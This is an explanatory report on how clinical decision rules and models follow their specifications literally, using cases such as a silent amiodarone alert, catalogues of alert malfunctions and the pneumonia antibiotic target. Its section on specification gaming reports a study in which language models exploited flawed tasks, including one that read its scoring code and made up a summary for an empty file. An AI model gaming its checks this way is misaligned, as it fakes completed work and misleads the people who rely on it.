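# How clinical decision systems follow their specifications literally, and how developers guard against the wrong objective

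## What does it mean for a clinical system to follow its specification literally?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or health services advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two prescribed drugs interact or a score for the risk of kidney failure. *Clinical Decision Support*, from ONC, the US government office for health information technology, also counts ready-made sets of orders, documentation templates and reference material. But literal behaviour matters most in alerts, scores and recommendations, because they point a clinician towards an action.

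A clinical decision system needs medical knowledge in a form that a computer can use. If a doctor wants to keep a heart drug from damaging a patient's thyroid unnoticed (the intended goal), someone has to turn that goal into an explicit statement (the specification), and the software acts only on the statement. Following a specification literally means carrying it out as written in every case, including cases where the people who wrote it would have wanted something else.

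Specifications in medicine take three forms. The most familiar is the hand-written rule, which pairs a condition with an action. Most decision support now in use consists of rules that display alerts, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that suggests a lead test if a child is between 23 and 29 months old and has no blood lead result from the previous six months.

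A prediction model contains no condition of this kind. Its developers supply past records together with an outcome to predict, the target variable, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. Take a hospital that wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers must choose some recorded event to stand for sepsis, perhaps a billing code, perhaps the hour at which a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. The model then learns to predict that event, whatever was happening in the patient's body. (Health services looking for the patients in greatest need have used cost in the same way.)

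In reinforcement learning, software learns a course of action through training that maximises its total reward over time. A reward function assigns a positive or negative number to each outcome. For software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care, a developer might set the reward at +1 when a patient leaves hospital alive and −1 when a patient dies. The software then receives the same +1 for a survivor who needs dialysis for life as for one who leaves in good health, unless the developer assigns those outcomes different rewards.

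### An alert that fell silent

Amiodarone is a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. It commonly leaves the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive, so doctors at Brigham and Women's wanted every patient on it to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The team behind the hospital's outpatient record system wrote an alert to remind them. In outline, the rule was this:

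```
IF    the medication list contains drug code 40
AND   the patient started that drug at least 1 year ago
AND   the record holds no TSH result from the past year
THEN  suggest ordering a TSH test
```

The number 40 was the record system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009 that code became 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

The change had no visible effect for a year. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert kept firing for them. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, so the alert would never fire for them, but it would not have fired in their first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as existing patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. Nobody noticed this gradual decline, though a sudden drop to zero might have caught someone's attention.

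Adam Wright, one of the investigators, discovered the fault by accident in February 2013 while demonstrating the amiodarone alert in the record system. The alert failed to appear for several test patients who had been on the drug for over a year without a TSH test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day to cover both codes. Wright and colleagues counted 23,519 alerts over the faulty period. They estimated that a working rule would have produced 33,293, using a statistical model that was fitted to the periods when the alert was working and allowed for growth over time and quiet weekends. By that estimate, 9,774 alerts were missing, about 29% of the expected total. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

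In a narrow sense the software made no mistake. For a patient with code 7099, the condition "the medication list contains drug code 40" was false, and the computer evaluated it as false. Code 40 no longer referred to amiodarone, and nothing in the rule recorded that it ever had, or that amiodarone mattered because of its effect on the thyroid. A pharmacist reading the word "amiodarone" on a medication list would have needed no update. An explanatory comment beside the number might have helped whoever maintained the rule, but the software would still have acted only on the number.

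The same rule also contains a code for the TSH test, which can change too. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a 2018 collection of 68 cases by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes a laboratory that moved to a newer TSH assay and began to report results under "TSH3" instead of "TSH". A thyroid-testing alert there started to fire for patients who had just had the test. Clinicians are far more likely to complain about unnecessary alerts like these than about the missing alerts that result when the drug's code changes.

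### Where the meaning goes missing

A written specification can leave out part of the intended goal. The doctors wanted to catch thyroid damage in time, and a yearly test after the first year is a sensible but imperfect version of that goal. If a patient stops amiodarone after five years, the drug stays in the body for months and can still disturb the thyroid, yet the rule may stop covering the patient on the day a doctor removes the drug from the medication list. Another patient who had the test at a different hospital gets an unnecessary reminder. Wright, Ai and colleagues call this kind of fault a conceptualization error, which means the design itself is wrong, so a system that implements it perfectly still does the wrong thing. In one of their cases, an expert meant a rule to cover all heparins, a family of blood thinners, but listed the codes for only one type.

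Software can also differ from a sound specification because somebody builds it wrongly, which is a build error. At one medical centre, an expert correctly specified a chlamydia-screening alert for young women in a set age range, but an analyst mistyped the lower age limit, entering something like 10 instead of 16.

The amiodarone alert failed later than either of these. It was reasonably designed and correctly built, but it broke after a change to a drug dictionary that other people maintained. Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 were present from the day the rule went live and 31 began afterwards. These figures come largely from what staff noticed and reported, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs in hospitals generally. The cases do show that a rule can pass every check at launch and still fail later, and that the person whose action breaks it may not know it exists.

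### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the checks that these failures require verification and validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with the usual distinction, in which engineers ask "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes a similar distinction in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). There, verification is evidence that the output of each development stage meets that stage's requirements, and validation includes confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses".

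Verification checks a rule against a specification, so it cannot find errors in the specification itself. If the expert leaves half the heparins off the list, a tester who works from the list will pass the rule. The result also depends on what the tester treats as the specification. In 2012 the amiodarone alert still correctly followed "code 40", but it had been wrong for new patients since November 2009 if the specification was "patients taking amiodarone". Validation means checking whether a yearly reminder is the right goal, which a tester cannot do without somebody who knows about thyroids.

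The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product's initial production and distribution had introduced the defect. In its guidance, the FDA therefore tells manufacturers to revalidate software after any change, however small, and to check the effect on the whole system. This is good advice, but at Brigham and Women's it would have had to reach the people who edited the drug dictionary, because nobody had changed the alert itself.

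Under US law, some decision support software is not a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support or make recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations. A simple reminder about a blood test probably meets all four, in which case the hospital has to check it.

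### From MYCIN to language models

Clinical systems have used rules detached from their reasons since at least the 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford. MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics, though it never entered routine care. William Clancey, a computer scientist who tried to teach medical students from its rules, found that many omitted the reasons behind them. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight without giving the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A student who didn't know this could not tell when a dangerous infection might justify an exception.

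Clement McDonald published a trial of computer reminders to physicians in Indianapolis in 1976, although *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first use of such systems to the 1980s. By the end of the 1980s several hospitals had rules worth sharing, and a 1989 meeting at the Arden Homestead in New York State led to a common format for them, the Arden Syntax. Each rule in this format has a field that describes its purpose in free text for human readers, and the computer does not act on it. Curly braces enclose the parts of a rule that refer to a hospital's own database, such as a local drug code of 40, because those parts do not carry over to other hospitals.

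As hospitals adopted commercial electronic records, rules moved into those systems, and learned models followed. Even research on rule engines, the software that runs if-then rules, shows slight signs of this shift. Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, reviewed 28 studies of rule engines and found mostly database queries before 2015, dedicated rule engines and the Arden Syntax from 2015 to 2020, and some machine learning after that. Language models came last. Developers first train them to match existing text, then usually refine them with reinforcement learning, and a hospital adds instructions in ordinary prose. These instructions can include a purpose, which the line about code 40 could not.

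### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

A hand-written rule stays as its author wrote it. The amiodarone alert had a gap for more than three years, but no part of the software was searching for it. Training, however, searches through many settings or actions and keeps whatever scores best, so it may end up with ones that score well but don't serve the goal.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described an early version of this problem when he observed that monetary measures stopped being reliable once central banks used them to guide policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give his original version, in which a statistical pattern is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a health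 service paid clinics according to the share of their amiodarone patients with a TSH result on file, the share would rise, and some of the new results would go unread.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Intuitively, if very large errors are fairly common, the cases with the highest scores will mostly be those where the measure is most wrong.

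When a system finds such a case and acts on it, its behaviour is called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compare it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the mark. The standard machine example, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells, is a program meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its reward was the game's score, and it scored more by circling and collecting bonuses than by finishing the course. The silent amiodarone alert might seem to fit the literal definition too, but most writers keep the term for systems that optimise something, and this report does the same for clarity.

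Language models also exploit flaws in their specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave leading models, mostly from 2025, eight tasks in which an unintended action would score well. Every model took such actions in most of the tasks. In four pairs of openly available models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its task 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. Explicit instructions not to exploit the flaw reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero. None of the tasks was medical, but one resembled hospital paperwork. The model had to summarise a set of articles, and the file for one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of each answer, and made up a summary for the empty file.

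## How does clinical judgement differ from following a rule, and which does better?

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Drugs that slow clotting, called anticoagulants, prevent most of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely. Doctors have used a score called CHADS2 to decide which patients should take one. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for a previous stroke. The 2006 American guideline generally recommended warfarin, then the standard anticoagulant, for patients with 2 or more points.

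Software can apply this guideline easily. It looks up four diagnoses and a date of birth, adds the points and compares the total with 2.

A doctor who follows the same guideline also considers things the score leaves out. Suppose a woman of 78 with high blood pressure scores 2. The doctor knows that the score is meant to help prevent disabling strokes at an acceptable risk of bleeding, so if she bled into her brain last month, the doctor holds off on an anticoagulant, even though CHADS2 has no item for that. If her record shows no stroke but she drags her left foot, the doctor asks about it, whereas the software counts a missing diagnosis as zero points. The doctor would also notice that a birth date of 1 January 1900, which some record systems fill in when the real one is unknown, must be wrong, while the software would add a point for age. The doctor can also take the woman's wishes into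 account, as she may say that she would rather risk a stroke than live with regular blood tests and the fear of a bleed.

A programmer could write each of these exceptions into the software, and good decision support contains many of them, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. A doctor who knows the purpose of a guideline can recognise an exception the first time it comes up. William Clancey's students could not do this with MYCIN's tetracycline rule until they learned how the drug affects children's teeth.

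### The same weights every time

This freedom can make doctors less consistent. Given the same record twice, software adds the same points both times, but a doctor may judge it differently. In their review of the evidence, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl pointed out that tiredness, a recent case or even the order in which facts arrive can change a doctor's judgement of a patient whose condition is the same.

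Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this inconsistency makes clinical judgements less accurate. He studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements. The formula reflected only how that psychologist tended to weight the test scores, but it was usually more accurate than the psychologist because it weighted them the same way in every case.

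People also have trouble combining facts that they observe well. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system that doctors could not then treat effectively. They rated nine features of each biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

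Meehl, who treated patients as well as studying them, had set out the general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated collecting information from combining it, and asked whether a person or an equation should combine the observations into a prediction. Human observations can be used either way, since a therapist's impression that a patient is hostile can go into a formula as a number.

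By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl was cautious about these results at the time. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes passages in which he declined to endorse another psychologist's sweeping conclusion in favour of statistics, and noted that all but one of the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis or success in training.

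Some psychologists rejected the whole comparison. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of a group reoffend, it does not follow that a particular member has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person's own life determines what will happen. Many doctors feel the same about applying group statistics to the patient in front of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that frequencies are still the best guide to a single, unique event. Anyone who accepted Allport's argument, they said, would have to be indifferent between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five when forced to play Russian roulette once.

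*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. Grove and Meehl found no shared feature that explained the eight studies that most clearly favoured clinicians. They attributed those results to chance and to clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

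This is strong evidence, but it covers only one kind of rule. The formulas in these studies mostly came from data on earlier patients, and the investigators checked them against known outcomes. The amiodarone alert had no such basis, and nothing in the 136 studies suggests that a rule is reliable merely because it is explicit. The studies also didn't test whether the outcome being predicted was the right one. If a hospital cares about illness but trains a model to predict cost, the model may well beat clinicians in a comparison scored on cost without bringing the hospital any closer to finding its sickest patients.

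### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overruling a formula. In his example, an equation uses facts such as age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90%. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sample used to build it may not have included one.

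Medicine has many "broken leg" cases, in which an unusual fact about a patient makes a formula's prediction unreliable. Examples include the woman who bled into her brain last month and a patient whose family reports that he has been taking his wife's tablets by mistake. A formula can't cover every such case, however much data its developers have, because some won't appear in the data.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted all this but still advised against overruling the formula freely, because clinicians find too many exceptions like the broken leg. When clinicians are free to depart from a formula, their departures make predictions worse more often than they improve them.

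Some arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction for 1,000 patients and gets 800 right, and a doctor reverses 100 of the predictions. To avoid lowering the total, the doctor must be right in at least 50 of those reversals, although the formula is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. If the doctor picks which predictions to reverse no better than chance, about 20 reversals will correct an error and 80 will create one, so the total falls from 800 right to 740. The total would barely change if five of the 100 were true broken-leg cases.

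A 1984 experiment in their review, by Leli and Filskov, tested this directly by having clinicians identify progressive brain damage from intelligence-test results. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians working from the same test results classified 58% correctly. When the investigators also gave them the rule's answers, the experienced clinicians improved to 75%, which was still lower than if they had always agreed with the rule.

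Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that a clinician might do better than a formula alone by overruling it very rarely, and only for reasons as plain as a broken leg, but they said nobody had studied this adequately. Their experiments also mostly used test profiles on paper instead of patients, whereas a doctor in an emergency department can see that someone is grey and sweating.

### Do departures from rules help patients?

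Electronic records have since allowed economists to study cases in real care where doctors depart from a formula. But a disagreement between a doctor and a formula does not show which was right. If a doctor sends home a patient whom a model rates as high risk, there is no test result to check the decision against, and the doctor may have noticed something that was never recorded.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, dealt with this problem by following the patients. They used 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015, and trained a model on most of the patients to predict whether a test for a blocked coronary artery would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. The model had 16,405 pieces of information about each patient, all available at the start of the visit. The investigators then looked at how doctors had treated the remaining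 patients.

Doctors had tested many people who were very unlikely to benefit. For 62% of the tests, the cost per year of life gained was above $150,000, a common limit for good value. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it was about $1.35 million. Yet doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, where testing was good value.

Doctors were often right not to test the other high-risk patients. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 further positive tests among untested high-risk patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in this part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. They then added heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs), which the doctors had seen but the original model had not used, and the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one. If a hospital had let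 the original model order the tests, many patients would have had an unnecessary invasive procedure.

But the doctors had also failed to test some high-risk patients. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days reaches 2%. Only 0.15% of untested patients had a predicted risk as high as the top tenth of tested patients, but 15.6% of this group had such an event, and 3.3% died. The doctors might have recognised the danger and judged these patients too frail for treatment, so the investigators excluded everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors would order if they suspected any heart trouble. Even so, 4.3% of the highest-risk patients who remained had an event.

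The most convincing evidence comes from comparing patients who happened to arrive at the emergency department during shifts that tested more people with those who arrived during shifts that tested fewer. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. For those with the highest predicted risk, it cut deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. High-testing shifts may have differed in other ways too, but generally better care should also have helped low-risk patients, who did not benefit.

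Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that the formula that best predicted doctors' testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted actual blockages used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the facts they used, but they ignored many weak signs that together meant a lot, and they paid too much attention to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Dawes, Faust and Meehl instead describe people who do worse than simple formulas because they make the problem too complicated, though the same doctor could make both kinds of mistake.

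Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) found less reason to trust doctors' departures from a guideline based on the CHADS2 score. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, they followed about 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system from 2002 to 2013. They assumed each doctor learned of the score on the date CHADS2 first appeared in that doctor's notes. Before then, doctors prescribed an anticoagulant to about half of their patients, almost regardless of what the score would have been. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. Even so, doctors who knew of the score went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

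To find out whether those departures made sense, the economists applied a machine-learning method to individual patient records from eight randomised trials. They estimated how the drug's benefit varied with patients' characteristics, including some not in CHADS2. The drug cut the yearly risk of stroke by about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and by about 3 points for those near the bottom. The economists applied these estimates to the veterans and simulated other ways of distributing the same number of prescriptions. Treating everyone would have prevented 409 strokes a year per 10,000 patients and caused 187 serious bleeds.

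| How doctors choose patients for the same number of prescriptions | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 49.4% | 202 |
| At random | 49.8% | 204 |
| Strictly by CHADS2 | 56.3% | 230 |
| Strictly by the estimates from the trials | 60.3% | 247 |

The doctors' choices prevented about as many strokes as a coin toss would have. Strict use of the six-point CHADS2 score would have prevented 14% more, and strict use of the detailed estimates 22% more, with no increase in bleeding. Making every doctor aware of CHADS2 but letting them depart from it would have raised the number of strokes prevented per bleed by only 1%.

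Doctors most often defend these departures by saying that frail patients bleed or fall. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by comparing only patients with a similar predicted risk of death. The best rule still prevented 19% more strokes per bleed than the doctors had. Adding information on falls, bleeding risk and how likely patients were to take tablets regularly explained very little of the doctors' behaviour.

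These results come from a simulation and depend on the trial estimates holding for veterans in ordinary care. They also leave out patients' preferences. If a woman turns down warfarin because she fears a bleed, her refusal counts as a departure from the guideline, and if such refusals are unrelated to stroke risk, a doctor who respects them will seem to choose at random. But refusals would have to be very common to account for 40% of decisions. More likely, doctors had different habits, and most departures had little to do with the particular patient.

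The same economists also found a flaw in CHA2DS2-VASc, an expanded score that researchers proposed in 2010. It adds a point for disease of the blood vessels. The disease does affect how much a patient gains from the drug, but even one point, the smallest amount the score can add, overstates the effect. As a result, the longer score performed about as well as the old one. Software would apply this excessive weight to every patient, just as it applies the good ones.

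The two studies support something close to the rule of thumb in Dawes, Faust and Meehl. Departing from the formula is worthwhile when the doctor has strong evidence that it lacks, such as an ECG. A general sense that this patient is different has been a much less reliable reason. Neither study let software make a decision. How doctors respond to an on-screen alert is a separate matter, since they may dismiss it without reading it or accept it without thinking.

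### Four hours to antibiotics

People, too, sometimes follow a rule literally when they are free to serve its purpose, especially when someone publishes their results.

Pneumonia kills many older patients, and in the 1990s some in American hospitals waited a long time for their first antibiotic. Research then linked a first dose within four hours of arrival to 15% lower mortality at 30 days, according to *A reality check for a widely-used performance measure* (Today's Hospitalist, 2006). Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, adopted four hours as a quality standard. Hospitals' scores became public in 2004.

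The score was the percentage of adults discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia who had received an antibiotic within four hours of arrival. A doctor might have a breathless patient who has been in the emergency department for three and a half hours and whose X-ray is unclear. Giving him an antibiotic raises the hospital's score if he turns out to have pneumonia, and doesn't affect it if he turns out to have heart failure, because he is then left out of the calculation even though the drug was unnecessary. Waiting for a clear diagnosis can only lower the score, so a doctor who wanted the highest score would give antibiotics to every patient who might have pneumonia.

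In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter, Flanders and colleagues, 2008), Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, and three colleagues argued that this had happened. They criticised the measure for pressing doctors to treat patients before they knew what was wrong. In a companion article, the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter called it "the first truly dangerous measure in the era of public quality reporting" and wrote that thousands of patients had received antibiotics for what proved to be heart failure, a clot in the lung or some other condition that antibiotics do not treat.

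He traced the fault to the target's design. The research behind it had studied patients already known to have pneumonia, but the target applied to people not yet diagnosed. When asked in the comments how a committee of experts had missed this, Wachter suggested that lung and infection specialists mostly see pneumonia patients after the diagnosis is obvious. Emergency doctors, who see them earlier, did not help write the measure. This is the same kind of conceptualization error as the incomplete list of heparins, although here people carried out the faulty specification.

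The original link with mortality may also have been weaker than it looked. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes little evidence for any specific time limit, and describes a department where the sickest patients seemed to get treatment fastest because their illness was obvious. Delay is therefore partly a sign that a case is hard to diagnose. Some patients have unusual symptoms or cannot describe them. In an editorial covered by the medical news site HCPLive, emergency physician Jesse Pines argued that regulators should not expect doctors to find such "occult pneumonia" within four hours.

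The critics' most direct evidence came from one emergency department in Baltimore. According to NEJM Clinician, the study compared patients admitted with pneumonia in the winter of 2003–04, when the recommended limit was eight hours, with those admitted a year later under the four-hour limit. Doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia in the later period, O'Reilly (2008) reported. O'Reilly also mentioned a study that tied excess antibiotic use under the target to an outbreak of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. The Baltimore study had industry funding, and because it covered a single department, something else may have changed there between the two winters.

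National data gave defenders of the target a better case. In *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, Friedberg and colleagues (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting began and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals with higher scores did not diagnose pneumonia significantly more often, but their patients saw a doctor sooner, whatever their symptoms. Patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes in the top-scoring fifth of hospitals and 66 minutes in the bottom fifth. If hospitals improved their scores by shortening waits, the target was working as intended.

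These findings conflict less than they seem to. The national survey recorded what doctors diagnosed but not whether they were right, so it would miss a hospital that overdiagnosed some patients and overlooked others in equal numbers. It also left out patients who arrived confused or feverish without a cough, for whom the diagnosis is hardest. Friedberg and colleagues pointed to an earlier study of hospitals in a scheme that paid for good scores, where higher-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease. The target probably distorted care in some hospitals, perhaps more where money was at stake, without changing national prescribing much.

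Misdiagnosis also had causes other than the target. Long after the four-hour rule had gone, *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (2024) found that 12.0% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals were inappropriately diagnosed. Older people, those with dementia and those who arrived confused were at the highest risk.

Doctors who disliked the target could complain about it, and they did so loudly. The authorities extended the limit to six hours and excluded cases of "diagnostic uncertainty" from the score. The exclusion added to the specification an exception that emergency doctors had already been making before anyone measured them. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients receive their first dose while still in the emergency department.

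## How do hand-written clinical rules go wrong?

Emergency doctors working under the four-hour antibiotic target could object to it, but when software carries out a faulty rule, nothing changes until a person notices that an alert is wrong or missing. Before 2018, researchers had published only scattered reports of how such failures happen.

Wright and colleagues described 68 malfunctions that year, by far the largest collection up to then. They defined a malfunction as an event in which decision support "does not work as designed or expected", which covers faults in design as well as implementation. The largest share came from 92 interviews with people who write, manage or use alerts at five American healthcare organisations. Specialists elsewhere submitted more through an online form. To find faults that nobody had reported, the investigators searched at least a year of daily alert counts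 from four organisations for sudden jumps and drops, and read the comments clinicians at one site had typed when they dismissed alerts.

This produced 82 cases. The investigators dropped nine with too little detail and five that seemed unrelated to decision support. The remaining 68 came from 14 sites: eight academic medical centres, four large care networks and only two community hospitals.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
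|---|---|---|
| Build error | 14 | A rule for an inhaled drug also fires for the nasal spray |
| Conceptualization error | 11 | An expert lists only one type of heparin |
| New code missing from the rule | 10 | A list of carbamazepine products lacks a new brand |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | Staff accidentally move an unfinished rule into the live system |
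| Changed values | 6 | The record system starts storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug-classification service answers "false" to every query, so patients already on aspirin trigger aspirin reminders |
| Message does not match logic | 3 | An alert says heart disease is on the patient's problem list when it isn't |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 | A flu-vaccine reminder stays off because the person who enables it each year is on leave |
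| Change to a shared component | 1 | Correcting a list of heart-disease codes for one rule breaks another rule |

In 33 of the cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Another 14 rules fired for the right patients but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. One alert about sickle cell disease offered "Patient does not have gestational diabetes" as the reason for dismissing it. The last three rules slowed the whole record system. Failures to fire are probably undercounted, since clinicians seldom report a missing alert.

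Malfunctions are widespread. In an earlier survey by the same group, 93% of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, had seen one at their own organisation, and 65% saw at least one a year on average. Much less is known about harm to patients. Researchers who searched three databases in April 2022 found 28 articles describing 130 malfunctions in rule-based systems, but only 29 of those descriptions (22%) mentioned a possible effect on patients. They also added causes missing from the 2018 list, including hardware faults and organisational policy.

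### Three rules about drugs

To tell a conceptualization error from a build error, someone has to trace the rule back to the step where the mistake entered.

In the heparin case, the expert's list included unfractionated heparin but omitted the other main type, low-molecular-weight heparins such as enoxaparin, and the finished rule used the same list. When a patient receives enoxaparin, the software doesn't find the drug's code in the list and shows nothing. Every step after the expert's list went as planned, so the system followed a wrong specification literally. The expert may have known that enoxaparin is a heparin. As Wright and colleagues point out, a conceptualization error can occur when a designer thinks of an issue but doesn't record it.

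Fluticasone is a steroid that people with asthma inhale and people with hay fever spray into their noses. In this example of a build error, the expert correctly designed the alert for patients who inhale the drug, but the person who built the rule entered the drug without its route (how it enters the body). As a result, the alert also fires when a patient with hay fever has the nasal spray on her medication list.

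Patients who take carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, need regular blood tests to check its level. One medical centre had an alert for patients who had taken it for at least 365 days and had not had a test in the past 365. The rule recognised the drug through a list of codes for its brands and formulations, and the list was complete when the rule went live. Then regulators approved Equetro, a new extended-release brand with the same active ingredient and the same need for blood tests. Staff added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could prescribe it, but nobody added it to the rule. Some doctors switched from prescribing an older brand, Tegretol-XR, to prescribing Equetro, and the alert did not cover patients who took the new brand.

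This resembles the amiodarone alert, except that the cause was a new product rather than a change to an existing code. In both, the software followed a specification that had been right but was now out of date. The same is true of the six cases of changed values. For example, a rule expects a number for a patient's potassium but receives the words "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that the blood cells had burst and spoiled the sample. These six cases, the 11 conceptualization errors and the 10 missing codes add up to 27 of the 68 cases in which the software applied a wrong or outdated specification. Most of the other 41 were failures to build, install or run a sound design correctly.

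### Lists that are too short or too long

A value set is a list of codes that stands for a clinical concept in a rule. Defining the value set by ingredient instead of by product adds every new brand automatically, which seems to solve the carbamazepine problem, but it creates the opposite problem of including products the rule should not cover. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found this in several of the nine cases in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*.

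Varenicline is a tablet that helps people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already receiving any, and it identified existing treatment by ingredient. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, its ingredient automatically placed it in the value set, the alert's list of smoking treatments. A smoker who used the spray for dry eyes then counted as receiving help to quit, so the alert did not appear. One of the investigators discovered the fault after he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

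An over-inclusive drug list can cause false alarms if the drugs on it trigger an alert, or missed alerts if they suppress one. Transplant patients who swallow cyclosporine need checks on the level in their blood, but people who use cyclosporine eye drops do not. One alert did not take the route into account and recommended checks for both groups. One user typed, "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" Several organisations had the opposite problem with alerts recommending a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease. Timolol eye drops for glaucoma contain a beta-blocker, so heart patients who used them appeared to be on treatment already and the alerts did not fire.

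One record system suppressed warnings about duplicate drugs whenever the two drugs were given by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but the setting also applied to anticoagulants. A doctor who prescribed an injected anticoagulant for a patient already taking one by mouth therefore saw no warning, although the combination was probably inappropriate. Wright, Nelson and colleagues recommend choosing the setting separately for each drug.

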